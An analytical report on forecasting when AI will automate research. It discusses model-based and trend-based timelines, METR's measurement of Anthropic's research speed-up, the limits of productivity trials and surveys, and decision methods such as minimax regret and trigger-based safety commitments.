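All three models are attractive because their feedback loops can show AI accelerating research before the acceleration appears in the data, which a trend line can't do. But a feedback loop helps only if the modeller gets its strength about right. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes its later dates, compared with its predecessor's, largely to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. METR's evidence suggests that lowering those expectations was a mistake.

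In November, Lifland and colleagues tried several fixes. They kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and they extended some simple trends to the point where a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
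| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The forecasters settled on 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

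The filtered model gives the earliest date, but that date is perhaps the least well supported. Even among Kokotajlo's simulations, under 4% had a speed-up that large by November, so the date comes from a small group of runs with unusual parameters. Filtering is the right response if the model is sound and the world followed one of its rarer paths, but if the model is wrong, the remaining runs may match November by accident. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues listed possible faults in the model but did not firmly conclude which one was responsible.

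The structural model predicted the speed-up no better than the simple trends did, and its date after the repair differs from theirs by at most 16 months. Its advantage is that the forecasters could ask whether coding, research taste or compute had caused its miss, even if they couldn't yet answer, whereas a trend line that misses has only a slope to correct.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

Those forecasts changed in response to a measurement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

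The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR says this may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

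Because of the redactions, outsiders have to take much of this on trust, and there are other reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies. But METR depends on them for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

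Even so, the assessment changed minds in a way that no model had. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra explains that doubling the overall rate of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute, algorithmic progress has to be about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour, because 9^0.5 = 3. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of very roughly ten times.

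That figure depends on the exponent for labour, which nobody has measured well. Cotra's equal split gives 0.5, while Kwa's assumptions in February imply 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.35, tripling the rate would take 23 times the labour, and at the middle of his range, about 190 times. Nobody believes that Anthropic's researchers are working 190 times as fast, so either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or AI is helping in ways that these equations don't describe, such as choosing better experiments.

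The obvious way to measure the labour speed-up directly is a controlled trial. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one and compared the times. That trial found that AI slowed developers down. A follow-up found them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable by then. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to help so much that they didn't want to risk having to work without it.

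Suppose AI triples a developer's speed on half the work and doesn't change it on the other half. The developer is 1.5 times as fast overall, but the trial finds no effect if the developer submits only tasks from the second half.

Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. Someone who works on three one-hour tasks in parallel and finishes them all in two hours appears half as fast on each task but is 1.5 times as fast overall. METR has looked at other methods. For example, it used 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code to estimate an upper bound on the gains.

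Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's ability to judge their own productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The same month, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a later claim of a fourfold gain and calls it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

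Forecasters can also look at the code itself. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several economic models to that figure and found that researchers' total output had more than doubled in all of them, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before, though others at METR disagreed.

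| Evidence | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, 2025 | Time per task | 0.8× |
| METR's follow-up, early 2026 | Time per task | 1.04× to 1.2× |
| METR's survey, May 2026 | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4× to 2× |
| Kwa's calculation, July 2026 | Researchers' output, inferred from code | Over 2× |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Coding, self-reported | 4× |
| Anthropic staff, informally, autumn 2026 | Work with internal models, self-reported | 12× |

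These estimates differ partly because they measure different people, tasks and models, but the disagreement also affects forecasts. Kokotajlo's simple uplift model from August starts from a coding uplift of 2, doubles the gain above 1 every five months and puts an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, so the model forecasts an automated coder in May 2028. Starting from the trial's 1.2 gives spring 2029, and starting from the staff survey's 4 gives September 2027. This large disagreement about current uplift moves the date by about 20 months, so direct measurement is most useful when the event is close.

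### Decisions that don't need a date

Some methods are designed for choosing a policy without first settling on a timeline. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND described one of them, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy and run a model thousands of times with different combinations of uncertain inputs, without deciding how likely each combination is. They look for the conditions under which the policy fails, change the policy to cope with them, and repeat. They wait until the end to ask how probable those conditions would have to be to justify a different choice.

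RAND researchers used this approach with a water agency in southern California. They found that its long-term plan was vulnerable mainly when a drier climate coincided with less imported water and less rain reaching the groundwater, so the agency could watch for those changes. AI policy has no equivalent of the water model. Analysts can simulate thousands of arrival dates but would still have to guess how much a given law or research programme reduces the risk for each one.

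Scenario planning needs less mathematics. Planners write a few detailed accounts of the future and ask what their organisation would do in each. The best-known success is at Shell, where planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the shock of 1973, though it is hard to know how much they contributed to the company's later performance. *AI 2027* is also a scenario, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that they filled it with concrete predictions so that people could check it. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

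A simple rule for comparing policies across scenarios is to choose the one whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario. In this invented example, an emergency programme puts everything into measures that work within two years, a long research programme trains people and funds basic science, and a staged programme does some of each and expands if AI progress speeds up. The scores measure how much good each programme does, with the regret in brackets.

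| Policy | AI arrives in 2028 | 2035 | 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 80 (0) | 45 (15) | 15 (75) | 75 |
| Long research programme | 10 (70) | 60 (0) | 90 (0) | 70 |
| Staged programme | 50 (30) | 55 (5) | 70 (20) | **30** |

The rule picks the staged programme, which isn't the best choice for any of the three dates. A forecaster who has probabilities for the dates can check whether they support the same choice. If the middle date has a 30% chance, the staged programme also has the highest average score as long as the chance of early arrival is between 26% and 49%. To prefer another option, a forecaster would need to be fairly sure about whether AI was coming early.

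But the rule would give the same result even if early arrival had a one-in-a-million chance. Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose somebody proposes a programme that scores 150 in 2050 and zero at the other dates. Its largest regret would be 80, too high for it to be selected. But its score for 2050 would raise the staged programme's largest regret to 80 as well, so the rule would now select the long research programme, whose largest regret is 70.

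### Do policies that suit every timeline exist?

The staged programme looks good because the example gives it good scores, but real compromises may be much worse. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might try to influence the present government, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade becoming an expert. A person who does half of each may achieve little. If the staged programme scored only 20, 30 and 35, the rule would still select it, with a largest regret of 60, even though it would do at most half as much good as the best policy for each of the three dates.

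A society can hedge better than a person can, because some people can prepare for 2028 while others prepare for 2050, and nobody has to split their effort. Governments can also put off some choices. They can pay now for things that take years to develop, such as trained inspectors and secure data centres, and commit in advance to stricter measures if AI reaches a stated level. But for measures that are costly, slow and useful only if AI comes early, somebody still has to judge how likely early arrival is.

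A commitment with a trigger replaces a long forecast with a short one, because the trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready:

**trigger level = dangerous level / (yearly growth factor)^(years needed to respond)**

Suppose a safeguard takes a year to put in place and must be ready when AI can do month-long tasks. If horizons double every seven months, work on the safeguard should start when they reach 51 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it should start at 17 hours, a level the best models have already passed. The typical error over one year, 1.7 doublings, would justify dividing either figure by about three. This approach still requires a growth forecast, but only for the year it takes to respond, and an error of that size is much easier to allow for than the error in a ten-year forecast.

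A company can choose a trigger and still leave it unclear whether the trigger has been crossed, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

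The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible when the 95% interval for the related benchmark estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that requires action when the best estimate reaches 2 would not yet apply to METR's figure of 1.9. A rule that requires action unless the company can rule out 2 would already apply, and one that requires action only once the company is confident the figure exceeds 2 might not apply for a long time. A trigger therefore has to specify who measures and what happens while the answer is uncertain. In this case, the company that stood to lose from acting also controlled most of the evidence.
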